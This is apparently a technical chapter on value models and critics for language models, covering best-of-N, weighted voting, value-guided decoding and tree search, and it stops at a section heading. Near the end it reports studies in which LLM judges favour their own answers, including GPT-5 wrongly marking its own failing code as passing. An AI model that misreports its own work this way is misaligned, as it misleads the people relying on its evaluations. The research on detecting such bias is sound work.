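Some critics are unsuitable for reuse after training, however accurate they are. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* improves training by also giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. This is practical because developers normally discard the critic after training. New problems come without a reference answer, so such a critic would be missing one of its inputs.

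The same study limits the critic's values to the range of possible rewards, here 0 to 1. The critics with this limit had higher explained variance than a baseline without it, though the baseline also scaled the advantages differently. Values outside the range aren't necessarily a problem for best-of-N, which uses only their order. In Li and colleagues' run, 56% of the critic's scores at step 300 were below 0 or above 1, yet its AUROC was higher than at step 200, when only 4% were.

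### Training one network to solve and to judge

RL$^V$ adds the judging task to a training method that has no critic. The combined objective is

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y, I)\big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $I$ the question whether the solution is correct, and $c$ the right answer, "Yes" or "No". The weight $\lambda$ sets how much judging counts relative to solving. Sareen and colleagues balanced the correct and incorrect solutions in each batch, so the network couldn't do well by always giving the more common verdict. The extra task needs no new solutions or labels.

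Most of their experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset. The comparison model went through the same reinforcement learning without learning to judge, and scored its solutions by the probability of "Yes" when asked the same question. With 512 solutions per problem, RL$^V$ had these results:

- On MATH500, it was 4% more accurate than the comparison model, and it needed up to 32 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.
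- On physics questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was more than 10% more accurate with weighted voting, although it had trained only on maths.
- It also did better on MATH², a harder set in which each problem combines two skills from MATH.

The paper's headline figure is a gain of over 20% on MATH. The 4% figure is a better measure of selection, because both models had 512 samples. But it also includes some improvement in solving, since training to judge made single answers more accurate in some runs.

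Another experiment separates the two effects better. Sareen and colleagues used the trained verifier to choose among solutions from the original model, before reinforcement learning. Weighted voting with the verifier's scores was 5% more accurate than majority voting on the same solutions. With many samples, weighted voting brought the original model's accuracy close to the trained model's, even though with a single answer the original model's accuracy was 34.1% and the trained model's was 58.6%.

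The verifier had learned from the trained model's solutions, so this also shows that it could judge another policy's answers. That is less surprising for finished answers than for partial ones, because a finished solution is correct or incorrect whichever model wrote it. Matching the critic to the policy therefore matters less for best-of-N selection among whole answers than for guiding generation.

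For problems that need long reasoning, Sareen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They varied the number of solutions and their maximum length. RL$^V$ did 1.2 to 1.6 times as well as the baselines, and the advantage was clearest with long solutions.

They also used the verifier to decide when more computation was needed. If confidence in the winning answer fell below a set threshold, the model tried again with a higher length limit, up to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose steadily as the average length increased. The critic's estimates of difficulty are useful here because the decision depends on which problems need more work rather than on which attempt is best.

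### Separate heads and the cost of joint training

A more conventional design attaches a value head to the policy and trains it on the same correctness labels. Sareen and colleagues tried this with both cross-entropy and squared-error losses, and the resulting models were worse than RL$^V$ at both solving problems and judging answers. Answering in words may work better because it uses the network's existing output layer, whereas a new head has to be trained from scratch.

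RL$^V$ was about as accurate as a separate verifier trained on the logged solutions from the same run. Sharing a network therefore saved the memory a second model would need, with little loss of accuracy in judging solutions. This accuracy was measured on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions overall. Unless each problem supplied as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, a verifier can still raise its score by recognizing which problems are hard, so the figure may overstate how well it ranks attempts at one problem.

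Joint training can damage the policy. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$ increased the verifier's accuracy from about 50% to about 80% but lowered the share of problems the policy solved with a single answer from about 54% to about 35%. Suppose for simplicity that every problem has the same success rate and that the verifier answers only yes or no. Best-of-2 with the weaker policy and the better verifier would then be right 49% of the time, less often than a single answer from the stronger policy. Accuracy would rise to 57% with three candidates but could not exceed 68% with any number, because about a third of the answers the verifier accepted would be wrong.

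The trade-off between solving and judging was milder with leave-one-out PPO, a version of PPO that replaces the critic with the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. The model solved problems best at a middle setting, around $\lambda = 1$, where it also judged answers well. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method, and a developer would need to check both abilities before choosing a weight.

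### Best-of-N or weighted voting

In weighted voting, an answer $a$ wins or loses on the summed scores of the solutions that reach it:

$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_{i:\ \text{answer}_i = a} s(x, y_i).$$

An answer's total is the number of solutions that reached it multiplied by their average score. A correct answer that appears in 20% of solutions beats a wrong answer that appears in 80% only if its average score is more than four times as high.

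As $N$ grows, best-of-N depends on increasingly extreme scores. In weighted voting, a rare overrated solution has little influence because each answer's share of the solutions and its average score stabilize.

In the earlier example, a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, while 1 attempt in 200 has a flaw that gives it the top score. With 512 candidates, best-of-N was right only 8% of the time. If the correct solutions score 0.8, the flawed ones 0.9 and the other wrong ones 0.1, the scores for the correct answer add up to about 82. The scores of all the wrong solutions add up to only about 43, so the correct answer would win even if those solutions all agreed on one answer.

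If the ordinary wrong solutions scored 0.3 instead, they would total about 124 and win whenever they agreed on an answer. More samples wouldn't help, because the wrong answer would keep its lead. Weighted voting protects against rare scoring errors but not a common mistake that the critic marks down only slightly.

If a critic scores every solution to an easy-looking problem between 0.90 and 0.95, weighted voting will almost always return the same answer as a plain majority vote. A solution with a score below 0 lowers the total for its own answer. More than half the scores from Li and colleagues' step-300 critic fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they would need rescaling before use in weighted voting.

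Sareen and colleagues found that weighted voting beat both best-of-N and majority voting on AIME when the model that writes short solutions generated at least eight per problem. For the model that writes long solutions, they report the same pattern in the main text but say in an appendix that best-of-N was the best strategy. The exam has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

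The results are clearer for models that weren't trained as judges, where majority and weighted voting both beat best-of-N by a wide margin. We should expect this when scores are poor, since best-of-N relies on them entirely, while weighted voting still benefits from agreement among the solutions. But voting requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It doesn't apply directly to essays or proofs, where two good responses rarely match.

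### Critics that reason before scoring

A standard critic reads a solution once and outputs a number. RL$^V$ does much the same, using the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a single reading may be too little computation. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Theorists have constructed tasks in which calculating the value function is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe that such a network can't do this in one pass, but it can if it first writes out intermediate reasoning. This shows that hard cases exist, but not that ordinary maths solutions are among them.

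In one experiment, researchers froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained standard critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to estimate the value of its partial solutions, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and accuracy varied sharply between seeds at every size. An engineer who trains only one critic may therefore get an unusually good or bad one by chance.

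Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success as an integer from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. The researchers trained the critic first on reasoning examples from GPT-5 and then on the policy's actual outcomes. GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had too little information about the policy.

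These critics became more accurate with size and varied less between seeds. Shan and colleagues also report that the critics ranked candidate actions more reliably than standard critics, and that policies trained with them were stronger. This is promising for selection, but the main comparison uses squared error on partial solutions. A critic can reduce that error by better judging how hard each problem is, which wouldn't change the order of attempts at the same problem. Knowing the policy's success rate doesn't help to order them either, because it is the same for every candidate.

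With only eleven possible scores, such a critic may give several best-of-N candidates the same top score, and the choice among them is then random. Scoring each candidate several times and averaging could break many of these ties, because a critic that samples its reasoning, unlike a standard critic, can give the same answer different scores. Averaging also reduces the part of the error that varies between scorings, but not mistakes the critic makes every time. Each scoring requires generating new text, so scoring could take a substantial fraction of the compute needed to write the answers.

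### Value information in models without a critic

A model trained without a critic may still represent how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict success from a language model's internal activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe's accuracy hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the inputs remained, and the researchers call these remaining inputs *value neurons*. Since the probe learns from the outcomes of the model's own attempts, it is in effect a critic that an engineer can add after training.

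Most of the tests of value neurons don't measure how well the neurons can select among answers, because the tests used activations from before the model had written any of its answer. All candidates for one prompt share that starting state, so a score based on it can't separate them. These early activations predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for a prediction based only on the length of the question. With activations from the end of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but that figure also pools different problems, so it doesn't isolate how well the neurons rank answers to the same problem.

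Setting the value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced one model's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers tested, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The model's reasoning evidently depends on these neurons. Xu and colleagues caution that some of them may simply have unusually large activations, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that their role is to represent value.

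A second probe is more relevant to selection. Xu and colleagues trained it to predict how much each paragraph changed the chance of success. They trained it only on paragraphs that changed that chance by more than 30 percentage points. They named the neurons the probe relies on *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. They then had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest.

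This solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the four candidates and 67.3% for a choice based on the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct. The gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points.

Some of the baselines look unreliable. For one model, majority voting solved 64.8% of the problems and random choice solved 77.3%, although voting normally does better than a single sample. Xu and colleagues also used the layer whose probe worked best, which would inflate the result if they chose it on the test problems. Even so, the experiment compares candidates for the same next paragraph, and the PPO critic in *VinePPO* performed close to chance on that kind of comparison. The probe had an easier target to learn than the critic did, because its training examples were averages over many continuations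 and excluded the small changes that are hardest to measure.

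## Using the critic while text is being generated

Value-guided decoding uses a critic to influence an answer while the policy is still generating it. The critic can adjust next-token probabilities, choose between blocks of text as the policy generates them, or guide a tree search that tries several continuations before fixing each token. Using the critic at shorter intervals gives it more opportunities to improve the text, but also lets its errors affect the text more often.

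### Why a critic can score unfinished text

PPO trains its critic at every position in a response, so the critic learns to predict the outcome from incomplete text. A reward model usually learns from pairs of finished responses, one of which people preferred. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

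The reward model's training loss doesn't include half-written responses, so two reward models can agree on every finished response and disagree completely about unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that the scores such a model gives to partial text can be arbitrary.

One fix is to train the critic on the beginnings of responses too, assuming that a preferred response begins better than a rejected one. Rashid and colleagues show that this can favor an opening that doesn't lead to the best answer. Suppose the best answer shares its opening with two bad answers, while a mediocre answer opens differently. People prefer the best answer to the mediocre one, and the mediocre one to each of the bad ones. The mediocre answer's opening then wins two of the three comparisons and gets the higher score, although only the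 other opening can lead to the best answer.

A critic's score for an opening has a definite meaning, namely the average reward when this particular policy finishes the text.

### Reweighting the next token

The simplest form of guidance multiplies each token's probability by an exponential function of its value and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

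This is known as an exponential tilt. At $\beta = 0$ the policy is unchanged, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability shifts to the token with the highest $Q$. Of all the distributions at a given KL divergence from the policy, the tilted one has the highest average $Q$. Replacing $Q$ with the advantage $Q - V$ gives the same probabilities, because $V(s)$ is the same for every token.

In the earlier maths problem, the policy expands a bracket correctly 75% of the time and otherwise makes an error. The correct expansion has a value of 0.8 and the error has a value of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the chance of a correct expansion rises to 87%. With $\beta = 5$, it rises to 99.4%, and the overall success rate goes from 60% to almost 80%.

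*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula with values learned from recorded text. The method, ILQL, treats each token as an action. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model, learns to imitate that text. Another copy has output heads for $Q$ and $V$ and learns these values by implicit Q-learning. During generation, the system adds $\beta(Q - V)$ to the imitation model's log-probability for each token.

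A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, even those that make no sense in context. The critic has no data on those, and the exponential magnifies its mistakes. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million, and the critic overrates its advantage by 1. With $\beta = 1$ this is harmless. With $\beta = 16$, the factor $e^{16}$ is about 8.9 million, and if the other tokens have advantages near zero, the nonsense token ends up with 90% of the probability. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by adding the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of tokens that don't appear in the data. Removing unlikely tokens before the reweighting also often worked.

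One test of ILQL used a dialogue game in which the model asks questions about a hidden picture. The model loses a point for each turn until another system can identify the picture from the dialogue, and two more whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". Plain imitation scored −10.85 on average, imitation of only the best dialogues −7.48, and ILQL −5.57. Weighted imitation, the usual way to get a policy from implicit Q-learning, scored −5.96 with the same value function and was much more sensitive to its settings than ILQL.

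Snell and colleagues also compared ILQL with methods that sample whole questions and rerank them by $Q$, as EMaQ does with robot actions. ILQL beat two of these and was about four times as fast. A third, CHAI, did about as well when carefully tuned but took more than twice as long. These results favour token-level control, but some of the difference could come from the critics, because each reranking method had its own critic that learned values for whole questions.

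The amount of compute reweighting takes depends on what the critic outputs. A critic that gives one number per text has to run once for each candidate token. Rashid and colleagues built a reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass, which cut the average time to generate a summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. Their model is an external scorer, but a critic with a $Q$ output for each token, like ILQL's, also scores every token in one pass.

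### Tree search with a PPO critic

Reweighting uses the critic's immediate opinion of each token. Monte-Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous, also examines what could follow. In PPO-MCTS, the 2023 method of Liu and colleagues, each node of the tree is a partial text $s$ and each branch is a token $a$ that leads to a longer text $s'$. The system keeps a visit count $N(s)$ and an average value $\bar V(s)$ for each node, and a value $Q(s,a)$ for each branch. Before it fixes a token, it runs $S$ simulations, each with four stages:

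1. Select. Starting from the current text, follow the branch with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$
until reaching a node that the search hasn't explored. The second term favours tokens that the policy finds likely and the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets how much exploration counts.
2. Expand. Add branches for the $k$ tokens that the policy considers most likely at that node.
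3. Evaluate. Run the critic on the node's text, and use the result as the node's first average value and as the starting $Q$ of each new branch.
4. Back up. Return along the path to the current text, adding 1 to each visit count and updating
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s'),\qquad \bar V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}.$$

For unfinished text, $r(s,a)$ is only PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. After the last simulation, the system picks the next token with a probability that increases with its visit count. If a token looks good at first but leads only to poor continuations, the search visits it less often as it goes on, so the system is less likely to pick it.

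Standard tree search starts new branches at $Q = 0$. Liu and colleagues changed this because PPO values can be in the tens, depending on how the implementation scales rewards. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the true value of each is about 20, and $c = 8$. The search tries the first token and records a value of 20. If the second token starts at 0, its score is about 17 after 49 simulations, and the search still has not tried it. If it starts at 20, the search tries it on the second simulation. In the sentiment experiments below, the best success rate without this change was 79.66%, about 7 points lower than with it.

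### What tree search achieved

The main experiment used GPT-2-large policies trained with PPO to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse, in at most 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the training reward. The tree search ran 50 simulations per token with 50 branches per node, and best-of-N chose among 50 samples. The table shows the percentage of texts with the desired sentiment. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

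| Method | Positive target | Perplexity | Negative target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.44 | 3.57 | 65.28 |
| Best-of-50 with the critic | 51.47 | 3.56 | 65.62 |
| Best-of-50 with the reward model | 72.16 | 3.58 | – |
| Stepwise scoring with the critic | 62.47 | 4.94 | – |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.00 | 3.80 | – |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.72 | 3.42 | 91.09 |
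| PPO with five times the training | 75.50 | 3.87 | 83.63 |

Using the critic to pick the best of 50 samples was no better than taking a single sample, while using it in tree search raised success by 34 points on one target and 26 on the other. Replacing the critic with the reward model in the search lowered success by almost 6 points and made the text less fluent. This supports the argument that scoring partial text requires a model trained on partial text.

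Human raters agreed that the search steered sentiment better than the plain policy. For the positive target, they judged the search's text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the plain policy's in 27%. But for the negative target, they more often found the plain policy's text fluent (44% to 34%) and relevant to the prompt (50% to 30%). Automatic measures had not shown this loss of fluency.

Liu and colleagues measured toxicity by scoring the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaging over prompts. The average was 0.188 for the plain policy, 0.178 for best-of-20 with the critic and 0.124 for tree search. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. Generating background knowledge for commonsense questions with tree search raised accuracy from 58.69% to 59.11%. For a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, tree search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753, but using the reward model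 instead of the critic lowered it to 1.700, below the plain policy.

Each simulation runs the policy once and the critic once. If the two are the same size, a search with $S$ simulations per token is roughly $2S$ times slower than ordinary generation, or 100 times slower with 50 simulations. Reusing part of the tree for the next token saves some of this computation.

Tree search also has to return to earlier states, which is easy with text but hard for an agent that runs commands on a real computer. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid having to go back by sampling several commands at each turn and running only the selected one. They use a separate language model to select the command, but a critic could do it too.

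### Why search gained when best-of-50 didn't

The reward model reached 72% by choosing among 50 samples, so the samples did contain better texts that the critic failed to pick. Too little variety among the samples is therefore probably not the main reason for the critic's result, though it may still have limited how well any selector could do. If the classifier that supplied the reward also judged success, no way of choosing among 50 samples could have scored above about 72%. Tree search did, so in that case it must have built texts that sampling hadn't produced.

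The critic may have failed because of where it scored the candidates. Liu and colleagues note that PPO doesn't train the value after the last token to match the final reward. If best-of-50 used that value, it ranked the samples at the one position where the critic wasn't trained. Most nodes in a search are unfinished texts, which the critic was trained to score. They didn't test this explanation by ranking the samples on an earlier value.

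Search also makes many small choices instead of one large one. By the bound given earlier, choosing once among 50 whole texts moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 2.9, while choosing between two options at each of 20 tokens can move it by up to 20 × 0.193, or about 3.9. But making many choices isn't enough by itself. The stepwise baseline also chose at every token, and it reached only 62% with much less fluent text. It kept the policy's most likely tokens, then sampled among them using only the critic's values. The exponential tilt, which also uses the policy's probabilities, might have done better.

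Averaging may be another advantage. The search values a token by averaging over all the continuations it tried, so some of the critic's errors cancel. Averaging 25 nodes would make the errors five times smaller if they were independent, but errors on similar texts are probably related, which would reduce the benefit. Liu and colleagues increased the number of simulations and branches together, and success rose from 69% with 2 of each to 79% with 10 and 87% with 50. This fits the averaging explanation, but more branches also give the search more tokens to choose from.

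The same experiment suggests that some of the gain on this task comes from favouring likely tokens rather than from the critic. With one simulation and one branch, the system always takes the policy's most likely token and the critic has no influence, yet the success rate was 64%. However, this setting produces the same continuation every time, while the full search kept its outputs nearly as varied as ordinary samples.

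Sentiment is also easy for a critic to judge, since a single word can determine it. In maths, PPO critics ranked individual reasoning steps little better than chance, so they provide a weaker signal for guiding every token.

### Choosing between blocks of reasoning

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a critic to long mathematical solutions only once every few thousand tokens. Their critic is a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters, not a by-product of training the policy. They fitted it to the outcomes of a frozen policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

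For the training data, four DeepSeek models of different sizes generated a total of 14 solutions to each problem. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the 1.5B policy wrote one completion from each cut, giving 56 completions per problem and about 2.5 million overall. The critic learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. Its value for a partial solution is the probability it gives to "correct". Some of the partial solutions came from larger models, so the critic also learned how often the 1.5B policy succeeds from positions it wouldn't often reach by itself.

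With a budget of $N$ solutions, the search keeps $N/2$ partial solutions at a time. It samples two continuations of 4,096 tokens from each and keeps the half with the highest values. When all the solutions are finished, a weighted vote decides the answer. Wang and colleagues split larger budgets among several independent searches. The table gives average accuracy on 120 problems from four high-school competitions.

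| Method with the 1.5B policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 19.4% |
| Majority vote over 256 | 39.7% |
| Vote over 256, weighted by the critic | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with a budget of 256 | 45.7% |
| At least one of 256 correct | 63.9% |

Using the critic to weight finished answers adds 3.5 points to a majority vote, and using it to guide the search as well adds another 2.5. The second gain is three problems out of 120, and the reported uncertainties are 1.4 points for the weighted vote and 1.0 for the search. A control experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that guidance helps. They ran the same search with randomly chosen blocks but kept the critic's weighted vote at the end, and accuracy was lower at every budget.

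Guidance gave no similar benefit when the search ended with best-of-N instead of a weighted vote. One likely reason is that the surviving solutions have already won several comparisons by the same critic, so more of them are solutions it overrates, and best-of-N then picks the one it rates highest. In one of the paper's examples, the critic gave a solution with a serious algebra error a value of 0.337, higher than other rejected solutions with more obvious faults.

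Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding unfinished solutions. Up to half of the unguided solutions hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and guidance shortened the average solution from 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best among sizes from 16 to 16,384, and accuracy fell as blocks got smaller. A solution involves at most four choices with 4,096-token blocks but could involve 1,024 with 16-token blocks, and each of those choices is between passages too short to change the chance of success much. The PPO critic in *Unlocking the Critic* also did better with longer passages. It ranked attempts at the same problem barely better than chance after 256 tokens, but ranked them well after 4,096.

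More choices also let errors build up. If each choice has a 0.1% chance of discarding the only good path, the chance of losing that path is about 0.4% after four choices and 64% after 1,024. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) find in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can grow into catastrophic failures this way. Their method, VGB, sometimes deletes the latest piece of text and tries again, with probabilities that depend on the policy and the verifier. They prove that this makes generation more robust to the verifier's errors. VGB also beat the baselines on several measures in synthetic and real language tasks.

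### When guidance changes the text

A critic trained on text from the unguided policy predicts the outcome if that policy finishes the text without guidance. During guided generation, the critic also influences the rest of the text, and this mismatch could lead it to favor the wrong continuations.

With exact values it can't make the result worse than no guidance. If the guided policy always takes the token with the highest $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the unguided policy, its expected reward is at least that of $\pi$ from every state. Bhandari and colleagues extend this classical result to choices among sampled candidates. For text with a single reward $R$ at the end, the reason is short. A token's advantage is the change in $V^\pi$ that it causes, so the advantages along a response add up to

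$$\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \big[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] = R - V^\pi(s_0).$$

The right-hand side, averaged over guided responses, equals the improvement over the unguided policy. Guidance therefore helps if the tokens it selects have a positive total advantage on average, even if some of them are mistakes.

But this average is over texts written by the *guided* policy, while the critic was trained on texts written by the unguided policy. Suppose a misleading phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the unguided policy, and the critic overestimates its advantage by 0.5. With $\beta = 10$, the tilt raises the phrase's probability to about 13%, even though the critic's training data hardly covered it.

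A similar gap arises when the critic guides a different policy. When Wang and colleagues used their critic with larger DeepSeek models, the search beat a majority vote by 5.9 points for the 7B model and by 1.4 for the 14B model. On one of the four competitions, the 14B model's accuracy was 59.6% with the search and 67.0% with a majority vote. In these tests the critic is an external scorer, because it was not trained on those models' completions. The budget also differed between the two models, so the smaller gain for the 14B model may have more than one cause.

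### Refitting the critic on guided text

A direct remedy is to collect guided responses with their actual rewards, train the critic on them, guide the original policy with the new critic, and repeat. The phrase in the example would then make up 13% of the new data, and its poor results would lower its estimated value. Refitting also makes the critic predict the outcome if guidance continues, rather than if it stops now.

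Another example from Rashid and colleagues shows why this second change matters. One opening leads to an answer worth 6 or an answer worth −6 with equal probability, so its value is 0. A second opening always leads to an answer worth 4. The critic rates the second opening higher, which is correct if the policy completes the answer without guidance. But with guidance, the policy can take the first opening and then choose the answer worth 6.

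Suppose the policy picks each opening half the time, for an average reward of 2, and we guide it by the exponential tilt with $\beta = 0.5$. The first opening's share falls to 12%, but after that opening guidance nearly always finds the better answer, and the average reward rises to 4.2. Refitting the critic on these guided responses raises the first opening's value from 0 to 5.97. In the next round its share is 73%, and the average reward is 5.4. Refitting works only if guidance leaves some variety in the text. If we had always taken the token with the highest value, the first opening would never have appeared in the new data, and refitting couldn't have corrected its value.

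ILQL gets a similar effect without new text, because its training targets assume better-than-average choices later on. Snell and colleagues compared it with a critic that estimates the average outcome of the recorded behaviour. They built a version of Wordle in which the best strategy begins with the same moves as a bad one. ILQL valued those moves above the alternative, while the other critic valued them below it. The difference varied on real tasks. When the reward was for Reddit comments likely to get a positive score, ILQL reached 9.83 out of 10 and the average-outcome critic 6.23. In the picture game without the yes/no penalty, where the recorded dialogues were already close to optimal, the scores were −5.21 and −5.14, a difference within the margin of error.

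Rashid and colleagues go further and train their reward model to give each opening the value of its best possible completion, by requiring that

$$V(y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1}),$$

where $y_{1:i}$ is the text up to token $i$. This would rate the first opening at 6 straight away. It also puts a maximum over thousands of possible tokens into the training target, so overestimates can travel backwards through the text as they do in Q-learning. Refitting on guided responses avoids that if the targets are the rewards those responses actually received.

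## Self-preference and errors shared by policy and critic

Refitting a critic corrects only the errors that new outcomes expose. The policy and critic usually learn from the same outcomes and often share a network, so the critic may miss the mistakes its policy tends to make. Models may also favour their own writing. A critic can have either problem without the other, so each needs its own test.

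### A bonus for every candidate doesn't change the choice

*Self-preference* means that a critic scores its own policy's outputs higher than equally good outputs from another source. To test for it, we can take two policies, A and B, each with its own critic, and collect answers of equal quality from both. If $\bar s_{AB}$ is critic A's average score for policy B's answers, and so on, the amount of self-preference is

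$$(\bar s_{AA} - \bar s_{AB}) - (\bar s_{BA} - \bar s_{BB}).$$

Suppose critic A averages 0.80 on policy A's answers and 0.70 on policy B's. If critic B averages 0.75 and 0.65 on the same answers, both critics score policy A's answers 0.10 higher, and the expression is zero. Policy A's answers may, for example, be laid out more clearly. If critic B instead averages 0.65 and 0.75, each critic scores its own policy's answers 0.10 higher, and the expression is 0.20.

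Best-of-N compares only the policy's own answers, so a bonus that they all receive cancels out. The table shows how three critics might score four answers to a maths problem.

| Answer | Sound critic | Every score 0.15 higher | Critic that misses the wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Uses a wrong formula | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
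| Unfinished | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The correct answer still ranks first if the critic raises every score equally. Failing to detect the wrong formula changes the choice because the critic then overrates only the candidate that uses it. If all four answers used the wrong formula, the critic would overrate them all, but there would be no correct answer to choose.

*Correlated error* means that the critic's misses are concentrated on the mistakes the policy makes most often. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of mistake. Let $f_k$ be the share of the policy's wrong answers that contain mistake $k$, with one mistake per answer, and let $m_k$ be the chance that the critic accepts such an answer. The critic then accepts this share of the wrong answers:

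$$\sum_k f_k m_k = \bar m + K\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the $m_k$.

A critic might accept every correct answer and catch eight of ten kinds of mistake, but always miss the other two. If the policy makes all ten kinds equally often, the critic accepts 20% of the policy's wrong answers. If the two missed kinds make up 80% of the policy's mistakes, the critic accepts 80% of the wrong answers. When the policy is right half the time, a random choice among the accepted answers is correct 83% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second.

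A critic that misses its own policy's mistakes needn't have any self-preference, since it would miss the same mistakes in anyone's answers. A critic that adds 0.15 to the score of every answer from its own policy does have self-preference, but this doesn't stop it from picking the right candidate, because all the candidates get the same bonus.

### How much language models favour their own answers

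Most of the evidence on self-preference comes from language models prompted to act as judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was related to how well the models could recognize those summaries as their own.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores without measuring answer quality can falsely show self-bias when the other models write worse answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgment of each answer from the judge's own score. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, coding and multiple-choice questions with known answers, and found that judges still tended to favour their own answers when those were objectively worse.

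Even that doesn't establish self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong may struggle to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used questions where the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. They had the judge choose between its own answer and a better one, then between a similarly inferior answer from another model and the same better one. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, which included reruns of both earlier studies, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

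The results varied widely across models and datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 42%. On MATH500, the figures were 21% and 25%. Among Qwen2.5 models, the remaining preference on MMLU grew with size, from 3 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion. In the rerun of the news-summary study, GPT-4 showed the reverse of self-preference on one dataset, giving its own inferior summaries 47% of the vote and other models' inferior summaries 70%.

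The part that this control removes is more worrying for best-of-N. On MATH500 questions the judges had failed, they gave other models' wrong answers between 25% and 50% of the vote against a better answer, where 50% is no better than guessing. A model that can't solve a problem often can't identify the solution either. This correlated error harms selection even if the judge doesn't favor its own answers. The figures cover only those failed questions, so they don't show how much better the judge does on the rest. But Roytburg and colleagues note that many earlier studies found that models better at a task also judge it more accurately.

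Some judges strongly favor their own outputs even when a program can verify the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass certain tests, then measured how often they wrongly marked failed tests as passed. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely made the mistake on unrelated code. Its error rate there must have been at most 5%, since its rate on its own code can't exceed 100%.

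A strong model's bugs may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, though it was zero in the easiest. The other judges' ratios on this task ranged from 0.8 to 6. On simple instructions such as "no commas", all twelve ratios were between 0.98 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

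### The same answer in front of different judges

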